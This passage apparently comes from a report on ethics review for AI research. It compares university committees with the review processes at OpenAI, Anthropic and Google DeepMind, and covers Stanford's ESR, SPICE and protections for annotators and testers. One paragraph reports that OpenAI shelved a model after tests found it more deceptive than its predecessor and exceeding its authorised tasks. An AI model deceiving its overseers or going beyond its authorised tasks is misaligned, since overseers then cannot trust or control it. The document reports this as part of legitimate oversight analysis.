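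Jordan's proposal also has weak outside representation. It gives outsiders one seat in seven, compared with one in five on an IRB and two in five on an IBC, which is Jordan's model. Jordan compares the national tier to NExTRAC but wants it to review projects regularly, as NExTRAC's predecessor did until the NIH ended the practice shortly before the proposal. The predecessor is the better precedent for AI, because unusual cases are common and no agency like the Food and Drug Administration already reviews them.

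### Review bodies inside AI companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a new model can do and how well the safeguards work. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

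Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. Leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

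Anthropic divides the power differently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or deploying models. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

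The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. Their explicit approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. This is a sensible place for a veto, because every developer in a race can make that argument. But the officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the officer presumably has a large say in whether a case depends on marginal risk heavily enough to need approval.

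Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. These rules are stricter than an IRB's, but they leave a small pool of eligible reviewers, because many of the people who know how to test for dangerous abilities make their living by working with AI companies. Anthropic calls outside review an experiment and notes that no well-established organisations exist to do it.

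Staff at both companies can raise concerns about violations. At Anthropic they can report anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026), which should help those who aren't sure enough to make an accusation.

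Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, uses councils of its own managers and researchers. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) and recommends precautions. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, a model that reaches a capability threshold can be generally released only after an "appropriate" governance body accepts the written case that it is safe. That body may be one of these councils or another within Google. On paper, this gives the councils more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, but Google chooses their members and decides which body is appropriate.

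| Body | Who proposes | Who advises | Who decides | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | The researcher | Invited experts, who have no vote | The IRB | The IRB; university officials can also stop a study it approved |
| IBC, for work that needs prior approval | The researcher | Biosafety staff and consultants | The IBC, jointly with the NIH for the most hazardous work | The IBC, and the NIH where its approval is necessary |
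| Jordan's AI committee | The researcher | The national committee, on some projects | The local committee, with the national one for the riskiest work | Either committee, where its approval is necessary |
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and plan its safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated person | The board, by reversing the decision |
| Anthropic, normally | Internal experts | Other staff and usually outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, by withholding approval |
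| Anthropic, when marginal risk is central | Internal experts | Other staff and usually outside experts | The same two, with the board and the Trust | The board or the Trust |
| Google DeepMind | The model's developers | Internal safety specialists | A company council | The council |

### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people from outside the company, who were to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April,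 before it had met, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The quarrel was about who should sit on the council, but the council's design was also poor in other ways. It could only advise, and Google had not committed to following its advice or even answering it. Its remit was also very broad. When a body is supposed to represent society's views on AI in general, every appointment becomes a political statement. Universities appoint outsiders to thousands of IRBs with little controversy, partly because those members judge particular studies against written criteria. Jordan's insistence on narrow questions about the risks of particular projects would have helped Google, but it would also have kept the council away from some of the questions Google's employees cared about most.

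### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and argued that advanced AI needs precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

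Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that its approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and to learn how to ensure that models behave well when unobserved before building much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its monitoring.

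OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. The framework calls for a halt to the development of any model at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Because it had not concluded that Astra was at that level, it may well have followed its own rule, but it also interpreted the rule itself.

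The second example is stronger. In late September, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had dropped a launch planned for October. In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond its authorised tasks. OpenAI's internal reviews can clearly have consequences, since giving up a flagship release shortly before a developer conference is expensive.

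Robinson's complaint was about the general level of care, so these decisions don't refute it. A company can cancel a launch after bad test results and still rush the tests. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group pushed for either decision or executives made it on their own. The harder test of the group's influence would come if it wanted to stop a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

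### Whether in-house reviewers can be independent

IRBs and IBCs are in-house bodies, as company review boards are. A university appoints most of its reviewers from its own staff and benefits from the grants that approved studies bring in. Critics of company review often argue that people cannot judge their employer's projects impartially when their pay, promotion and shares depend on the outcome. But if working for the institution disqualified a reviewer, much of medical research would never have had independent review.

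In-house review can work, but only under conditions that AI companies mostly lack. The most important is the one-way veto. A university president can't approve a study that the IRB has rejected, whereas OpenAI's leadership can release a model against the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers also need to be secure in their positions. A professor who votes against a colleague's study seldom has to fear for their job, but the members of OpenAI's group depend on the people they advise for reappointment.

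An AI company can also have more at stake in a single review than a university does. A large university has hundreds of studies under way and can lose one without serious harm, but an AI company's revenue and the value of its employees' shares may depend on a single flagship model. Reviewers there face much stronger pressure to approve, so they need more protection than IRB members do.

Finally, IRBs have the government's backing. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all federally funded research on people there. A university that lets its IRB become a formality therefore risks the suspension of far more than one study. Funders can give reviewers similar backing on a smaller scale. Stanford's AI institute, for example, withholds a grant until its review panel is satisfied. Six large companies have agreed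 under a White House accord to hire outside auditors, who may also put some pressure on company reviewers.

University committees can lack independence too. Jordan's list of known hazards for review boards includes stacked membership, capture by powerful interests, and too little money or authority to investigate. A company that copied only an IBC's membership rules could easily end up with all of these problems.

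To make its reviewers more independent, a company could give them fixed terms and a veto over releases, and bar executives from cutting the terms short or overriding the veto. It could also reserve two in five seats for people with no shares in the company, and let any member take a disagreement to the board. The Trust's powers at Anthropic already include parts of this. But Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the Trust, while a university can't rewrite the Common Rule when its IRB objects to a study. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The second revision gave the Trust its say over outside reviewers, and the fourth reduced the number of employees who must receive the full, unredacted risk reports.

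## Reviewing a project before it starts

Reviewers have the most influence over a project before it starts, when they also know the least about it. The problem is worse for foundation models because their uses are so open-ended.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People can change a technology cheaply early in its life, but by the time they can tell which changes it needs, making them is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

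A language model can become expensive to change within months. Before training, the team chooses a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the team fits it mostly to English, a sentence in Burmese may break into several times as many tokens as its English translation, which makes the model slower and more expensive for Burmese speakers. A better tokeniser might take a few weeks of work at the start, but switching to one after training would mean retraining much of the model. However, the team may have no Burmese users at the start and no reason to think of them.

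Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could later correct, keep alternatives open and watch for signs of error, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. A reviewer who follows this advice will spend less time guessing what a model might do and more time finding out which of the team's choices are hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights is one such choice, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers within hours.

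### The SPICE balloon

SPICE, the British geoengineering project that helped shape the RRI framework, had to pass this kind of review. Its researchers studied whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the work took place at desks and in laboratories. For the one outdoor test, engineers planned to float a balloon a kilometre above a field in Norfolk and pump 150 litres of water up a hose to learn how the balloon and its tether moved in the wind.

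Two bathtubs of water could hardly hurt anyone, and a committee concerned only with physical safety would have approved the test quickly. The funders were more concerned about where it might lead. They would not let it go ahead until the team had met five criteria, which Stilgoe and colleagues list in their framework paper:

1. The team has identified the risks of the test, can manage them, and has kept them acceptable.
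2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has a plan for explaining the project and its purpose clearly.
4. The team has described possible future uses and effects, and has arranged to keep them under review.
5. The team has found ways to learn what the public and interested groups think.

An independent panel chaired by the social scientist Phil Macnaghten met in June 2011 and judged that the team had satisfied the first two criteria but needed more work on the other three. In September the funders postponed the test. Matt Watson, who led SPICE, wrote in *Testbed delay* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the project's scientists and engineers supported the panel's recommendation. By then the date of the test was public, and more than 50 organisations had signed a petition against it. Some feared that even studying climate engineering would give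 politicians an excuse not to cut emissions.

The team cancelled the test in May 2012, and those involved gave different reasons. Watson gave three in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). First, no international agreement governed such research, and he felt that even a harmless small-scale demonstration was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. Second, a patent application for the delivery technology had been filed before SPICE was proposed, and the project team learned its details only a year into the work. Third, proper consultation would take time, and the test was useful only while the project's computer modellers could still use the results, so further delay amounted to cancellation.

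Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team and one of the patent's applicants, told Physics World that the main funder had "taken a very long time" and that the team was tired of waiting. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the team never cleared the stage gate and that this was reason enough to postpone. Scientific American's *Canceled* (2012) reported no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly.

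The panel asked for more work but never rejected the test, which ended because of the time that work needed and the patent. Macnaghten and his colleague Richard Owen reviewed the episode in *Nature* (quoted in The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011) and concluded that the funders should have had the framework in place before anyone conceived the project, that nobody should have announced a date before the team met the criteria, and that the social research needed support earlier. The funders should probably also have asked about patents at the outset, since none of the five criteria covered them.

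A late review would put an AI developer in much the same position. If a team has already reserved thousands of chips for the spring, a six-month delay may leave it with a model that nobody wants. Reviewers will then feel pressure either to approve the project with little scrutiny or to stop it, whereas they have more options while it is still a proposal.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

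Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) puts the gate at the grant application. The pilot began in spring 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact*; HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI, which provides the grants. The founders wanted someone to consider harms to society, which IRBs may not weigh. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

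1. Applicants add a statement of a page or more to their proposal. They first describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that put the principles into practice.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit as usual and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
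3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the score, and the whole panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects.
4. Projects of low concern pass straight away. The other applicants must respond to the comments, by email or in a meeting with one of the panel's chairs, and may have to revise their plans more than once.
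5. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

HAI makes the final decision and could fund a project that the panel opposed, so the panel has less power than an IRB. The panel still has more power than most company reviewers, because applicants can't spend the grant until they have completed the process.

The founders added the principles and design decisions after seeing early statements. Applicants had named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which did nothing to reduce it.

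In one of the larger projects, six professors wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the training data would represent students from different backgrounds. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might learn to focus on those least likely to drop out anyway. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing the tutor with diverse groups, and working with experts in educational equity throughout. The first commitment would have been harder to meet if the team had already built a fully automatic tutor.

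The panel accepted much less from a project on sensing stress at work, where the obvious danger was that employers would use the sensors to monitor their staff. The applicants first promised to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the applicants explained how they would protect the data, but still said little about what would happen once a company sold the technology. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, though employers could ignore those explanations.

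### Results from the first year and since

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. The panel required a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and eventually supported every one. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants. Of those who answered, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

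These results are encouraging, but the sample was small. People from only 23 of the 35 seed projects responded, and the survey left out the large grants, which had received the most scrutiny. The published version of the study, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the share who reported an influence. The researchers were also judging their own behaviour, with no measure of what they would have done without the review, and a few had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR. "Willing" also needs some care, because 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to revise anything would return only if they had to.

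The interviews give a better idea of how much changed. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had done differently, and one of those four had changed the project's main research question. Six more were at an early stage and expected the process to shape their work later. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher thought the panel's advice on data collection might have helped, but had already collected the data.

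For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised issues that the applicants had missed. It was less good at helping researchers decide what to do about them. One researcher complained that the comments gave no sense of how serious each problem was, and another found the last round of questions "a little bit like busy work". Some engineers worried that a panel with a veto would block research into the problems that most need study. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can seek funding elsewhere, which protects academic freedom but means a determined team can avoid the review.

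By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) gave the US National Science Foundation (NSF) a breakdown of the risks that came up:

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening of existing inequalities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
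| Exclusion of affected communities from the work | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

The percentages count concerns rather than actual harms, and they depend on what the applicants and panellists know about. Professors who study inequality will probably identify more risks of inequality than virologists would, so a different panel might produce a different table from the same proposals. Nobody has published a follow-up showing which of these risks materialised.

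Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call still requires a one-page ESR statement and warns applicants that the panel may ask for more detail.

### A tool for predicting poisons

One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. It could help chemists drop dangerous compounds early, but someone could also use it to search for poisons. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers spotted this risk themselves with the help of examples in the ESR's instructions. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and to monitor how people used it.

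The panel encouraged the researchers to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. Stating a tool's intended use doesn't deter someone who wants to poison people, and monitoring works only if the developers host the tool themselves and can cut off a user's access. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then returned to the ESR voluntarily, and the ESR began developing a framework for dealing with AI misuse in biomedicine.

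The panel identified the risk more easily than it could address it, because nobody had written down a safeguard for it to require. Reviewers in this position can still make approval depend on a reversible choice, such as letting the team build the tool but not publish it until someone has worked out adequate protection.

### What other funders ask for

Few funders go as far as Stanford. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main funder of SPICE, adopted a version of the RRI framework in 2013. It expects researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act, but largely lets them decide how. REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, traces RRI's entry into the Horizon 2020 programme to a 2011 announcement by the European Commission. Horizon 2020's successor, Horizon Europe, has no separate programme for RRI, but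 applicants must answer ethics questions.

Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF ask applicants to describe possible harms in the same section where they already describe how their work could benefit society. The NSF could then add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. That would take less time than setting up a separate process.

Staff time is the main obstacle to copying Stanford directly. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences *Q&A*, David Magnus, an ESR founder, says that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that having staff or junior researchers screen proposals first could halve the number professors have to read.

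### BigScience and Apertus

Academic groups that train large models have mostly written their own rules. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Its members agreed on an ethical charter that committed them to values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility.

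The charter affected the choice of data. The organisers started with some of the world's most widely spoken languages, then let any group of three or more fluent speakers add another if they agreed to select its sources and guide how the team processed them. This included speakers in a practical way, because they made decisions that the project could not easily have revisited later. BLOOM eventually covered 46 human languages.

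BigScience relied on a licence to limit harmful uses of BLOOM. Anyone could download the model, but the licence prohibited uses including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and it required users to pass its restrictions on. A licence may deter a hospital or a large company, but it has little effect on people who hide what they are doing. Someone also has to notice a breach and act on it.

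Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its licence allows almost any use, and its developers focused on the training instead. They filtered out some personal data and removed material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including copies that others had collected before the opt-out. During training, they left a small share of tokens out of the signal the model learns from, to make it less likely to memorise long passages word for word.

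The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the developers made many of these choices without a regulator examining them first. Their approach is stronger on copyright and privacy, since a model can't reproduce a document that wasn't in its training data. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a useful general model will have learned plenty that someone could abuse. Neither project describes an outside ethics panel that could have stopped the training.

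### Researchers inside companies

Company researchers seldom apply for grants, so nobody can withhold their funding in the same way. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies about how they assess the harms of their own work. Most had no formal process for doing so. One researcher's team held several planned sessions on a project's benefits but discussed its harms only when they came up in meetings.

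Many researchers thought their work affected society only once it reached a product, and that the product team should therefore assess those effects. But the product teams were in a hurry. One researcher wrote a paper on the limitations of some AI models, and by the time it came out, the product team had already built the models into new features. Another worried about teenagers misusing a face-swapping algorithm but said nothing, to avoid dampening a manager's enthusiasm. A third said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged people from raising concerns.

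All but two of them also confused harm to society, which they were supposed to assess, with research integrity or the protection of study participants. The ESR's applicants made the same mistake, so any form needs to explain the difference at the top. A computational biologist in the study saw no need to worry about bioweapons, reasoning that the government would notice anyone making them.

Deng and colleagues developed an assessment template with these researchers and 16 experts, then had 15 research interns try it for a week. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 of them agreed that it added value to their research. One had assumed that a tool for blind people could have no bad effects, but found some and planned to change the design. The interns all worked at one company and had volunteered, so the trial is weak evidence of how a busy senior researcher would treat the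 template. One of the experts had found that assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers knew their managers and some top executives would read them.

### A one-page review form

If a first check flags a project for review, the project needs a second, more thorough form. The version below draws on the ESR statement, Deng and colleagues' template and the mistakes made with SPICE. The example is a hypothetical university project to adapt an open-weight model to explain welfare benefits to claimants.

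| Question | An adequate answer |
|---|---|
| What is the project for, and would something simpler do? | Claimants struggle to understand official letters. A search tool would solve part of this, so we will build that first and compare. |
| Which choices will be hard to undo, and when will you make them? | We choose the base model in March and decide whether to publish the weights in November. |
| Who could suffer if the model works as intended, if someone misuses it by accident, and if someone abuses it? | Advisers could lose work, a claimant could miss a deadline, and a fraudster could mass-produce false claims. |
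| What could others do by building on it? | A government agency could adapt it to flag claimants as suspicious. |
| What will you change because of each serious risk, who is responsible, and how can we check? | Every answer about a deadline will quote the official page. Our lead engineer will test 200 cases before any claimant uses the model. |
| Whom did you ask outside the team, and what changed? | We asked two advice charities, and dropped automatic form-filling. |
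| Who stands to gain? | One of us advises a company that sells benefits software. We have no patents. |
| What result would make you stop, and when is the next review? | We will stop if more than two of the 200 answers give a wrong deadline. The next reviews are before the first user trial and before the decision on weights. |

The reviewer then approves the project, approves it with conditions, sends it back or rejects it, and gives reasons in writing. Conditions should name a date or an event, because nobody can tell whether a team has met a condition like "consider privacy further."

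Reviewers can often tell when a team has filled in the form only to get past it:

- The answers would fit any other project equally well.
- The team names a risk and spends the rest of the paragraph explaining why it won't happen.
- All the risks concern study participants or data storage.
- Every safeguard is somebody else's job, usually that of the users or a future product team.
- Nothing in the plan, the budget or the timetable has changed as a result.
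- The team has already collected the data or started training.

The last sign is the most serious, since the form can then do little except record decisions the team has already made. Many of the researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed did not think about the impact statements that conferences require until the paper deadline approached, when the work was nearly over.

### Whether researchers can foresee the uses

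Researchers often object that they can't know how people will use their work, especially if it is a general-purpose model. They are right about the details, and if a review required a complete list of uses, they would have to make some of it up.

But many of the risks in these cases were easy to foresee. A few minutes' thought is enough to see that a toxicity predictor can be used to find toxic things. The ESR's panellists, who had no part in the projects, found new issues in about three-quarters of the seed proposals just by reading them. Magnus describes a team working on wearable robots that had thought carefully about its participants' safety but had not considered privacy when people wore the robots in everyday life. The team could have foreseen the privacy problem, but nobody had asked it to look for problems of that kind.

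The objection is stronger against the claim that early review prevents harm. A panel can raise many plausible risks and still miss the one that leads to harm, and nobody has yet compared the ESR's concerns with what happened to the projects. Teams may also drop something useful because of a danger that was never real. Reviewers should therefore be slow to reject a project because of a remote scenario, and quicker to require a test, a delay in publishing the weights or another review at a set date.

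The plan will change after the first review. An IRB requires researchers to submit an amendment when they alter a study, and Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for a short update with each annual grant report. A model project can change a lot in a year, so a second review should follow any change of base model, data or intended users, even a month after the first approval.

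## Protecting the people involved in building and testing a model

Building and testing a foundation model can harm four groups of people, whatever the finished product does: people who wrote the text or took the pictures the model learns from, annotators who label data and rate answers for pay, testers who try to draw out the worst material the model can produce, and users who may take part in experiments without knowing it. Human-subjects rules protect the users in some university studies but do little for the other groups.

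### What the Common Rule requires

Under the Common Rule, as set out in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it to stay unpublished, like a medical record. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. A team that only collects public posts therefore usually has no human subjects. A separate exemption covers the reuse of identifiable information that is publicly available.

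According to a National Academies history, the core of this definition dates from 1981, long before anyone could copy a large part of the world's conversations in a few weeks. Federal agencies must now re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years and look for new techniques that can generate it. Language models are an obvious candidate, because they can often guess a person's age, politics and location from posts that don't state them.

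If a study does have human subjects, informed consent is the default. Jordan lists what the researchers must tell people, including the purpose and length of the study, its procedures and foreseeable risks, how they will keep records confidential, whom to contact, and that anyone may refuse or leave without penalty. An IRB can waive consent only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk, the same limit as for expedited review.
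2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. The researchers will tell the subjects about the study afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

### People whose data trains the model

Because most training text comes from public websites, the Common Rule rarely covers the people who wrote it. European data protection law protects personal data even after someone has made it public. But a developer may use the data without consent if its "legitimate interests" outweigh those of the people concerned, who can then object.

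Real consent would be very difficult to get. If everyone who contributed to the 15 trillion training tokens of Apertus, the Swiss model, had supplied 100,000 tokens, about as much as a novel, the developers would have had to ask 150 million people. They could not have told those people what others would use the model for, and removing anyone's influence from the trained model would have been expensive. Much of the text also describes people other than its author, so a blogger's consent would not cover an ex-husband described in the blog.

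Developers can still do a good deal to protect people without contacting them for consent. They can leave out sites that mostly contain personal details, remove telephone numbers and addresses, test whether the model reproduces private facts, and publish a list of their main sources.

People may object to researchers using their public posts even when the law permits it. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a study of Reddit posts that a team led by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University retracted after complaints that it had distressed the community. The team had obtained ethical approval. Most researchers who use Reddit data don't appear to seek approval, since a 2021 review found that only 13.9% of such studies mentioned it.

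### Individual consent and its alternatives

The best evidence that relying on individual permission is workable comes from models trained only on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. In 2025, researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI released 8 terabytes of such text, called the Common Pile, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. So developers can build a useful small model from such text, though nobody has built a frontier model this way. An open licence is also weak evidence of consent to training, since many people chose theirs years before they had heard of language models.

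Opt-outs are easier to apply to the whole web. Since July 2024, the social network X has let users opt out of having their posts used to train its model Grok, and Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, concluded that this option satisfied Swiss law. EU copyright law also lets rights holders opt their works out of commercial data mining in a machine-readable form. Opt-outs favour the developer because most people never change a default setting. The person who wrote the text also may not control the setting. For example, a Reddit user cannot edit the instructions that Reddit gives to web crawlers, and Reddit has sold OpenAI access to its users' posts.

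Authors also cannot easily check whether a developer has complied. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents and found none that gives authors a general right to be credited when developers train on their work. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a scholar cannot tell from the summary whether the data included a particular article.

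Collective arrangements give people more bargaining power. British collecting societies are developing a licence under which AI developers would pay for published works through a common body, so authors would not have to find and sue each developer themselves. In a data trust, trustees with a legal duty to the members decide who may use their data and on what terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has done something similar. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, and it allows others to use the recordings only for projects that benefit Māori. But this worked because the speakers belonged to a community with an institution they trusted, and the 150 million hypothetical authors have nothing comparable.

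Community review suits sources that have recognised representatives, such as a forum or a patients' group. The developer consults the representatives before collecting any data and changes the plan in response. Representatives can be wrong about what members want, and forum moderators usually aren't elected, so individual members should still be able to refuse.

For web-scale data, individual consent can work only as a right to object, and developers should honour objections even when they obtain the material from an older copy. Collective licences can cover payment. Neither measure protects people whom others have written about. They depend on the developer's filtering and testing.

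### Paid annotators

Whether annotators are human subjects depends on whether the researcher obtains information about them. An annotator who marks which photographs contain a bicycle gives information about the photographs, while one who says which of two answers they prefer may give information about their own taste and politics as well as about the answers.

In *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022), Kaushik, Lipton and London found that some institutions treat all crowdworkers as human subjects and others almost none. They also identified a loophole. One team can collect ratings to train a model, which makes the raters ordinary workers. A second team can then use the ratings, with names removed, to study how the raters' opinions differ by age or nationality. Both teams may avoid full review, although a single team doing both would probably need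 it.

On the other side of the dispute, *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli et al., 2021) argues that language researchers have reduced the ethics of annotation to wages and overlooked risks such as distress and loss of privacy. It recommends applying the Belmont principles to annotation generally. Risk is a better guide to who needs protection than the definition of a human subject, which may exclude an annotator who reads descriptions of child abuse for nine hours a day but includes someone who spends five minutes rating their own mood. But an IRB would be poorly suited to overseeing employment conditions, since it has no expertise in wages or dismissals.

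The evidence on working conditions is patchy but worrying. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had labelled passages about sexual abuse, torture and suicide to help OpenAI build a safety filter. OpenAI paid their employer, the contractor Sama, $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Pay can be low in rich countries too. In a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by a trade union and the campaign group TechEquity, the median wage was $15 an hour and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, though workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Conditions also vary widely, because developers now hire doctors, lawyers and physicists to write and mark difficult questions, often for several times the survey's median wage.

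An annotator's consent would have to cover the kind of material involved and the foreseeable effects of seeing it. It would also have to be voluntary, which is doubtful if refusing means losing the job. The Common Rule lists economically disadvantaged people among those vulnerable to undue influence, and many annotators fit that description. Developers can protect annotators through their contracts with suppliers, which can set a minimum for the hourly pay workers receive, let them decline a category of material without losing pay, and fund health care that continues after the project ends. Developers should also talk to the workers directly, because suppliers have an incentive to report that conditions are good.

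### Testers who see harmful material

A developer that pays people to attack a model is usually studying the model, so the testers, like the annotators, are not human subjects. They become subjects if researchers also study them, for example by comparing how well novices plan a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Otherwise they depend on employment law, which may give freelancers little protection.

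Testers, unlike labellers, have to produce the harmful exchange themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) compares testing with the work of actors and therapists, among others. A tester may spend a morning writing as a child abuser and then have to stop thinking like one. Testers could borrow the routines actors use to leave a role.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes one careful effort at Anthropic to protect red teamers. The team recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from language models. It warned them about what they might see, told them to choose topics they could tolerate, and surveyed their well-being. Most seem to have enjoyed the work. But people who expected to hate it presumably didn't sign up, and an hour of working with text is much less demanding than months of viewing violent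 images.

Research on content moderators gives some idea of the risk of longer exposure. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya. They were suing their employers, so the figure doesn't measure how common the disorder is among moderators, but the diagnoses show that the injury can be severe.

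Before taking part, a tester should see a plain description of the worst category of material, with an example only if they ask for one. Managers can limit daily hours, rotate topics, and blur images until the tester chooses to look. Counselling should be confidential, or testers who want their contracts renewed will avoid it. Automated tests can spare people many routine attacks, but someone still has to check a sample of the results.

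### Facebook's emotional contagion study

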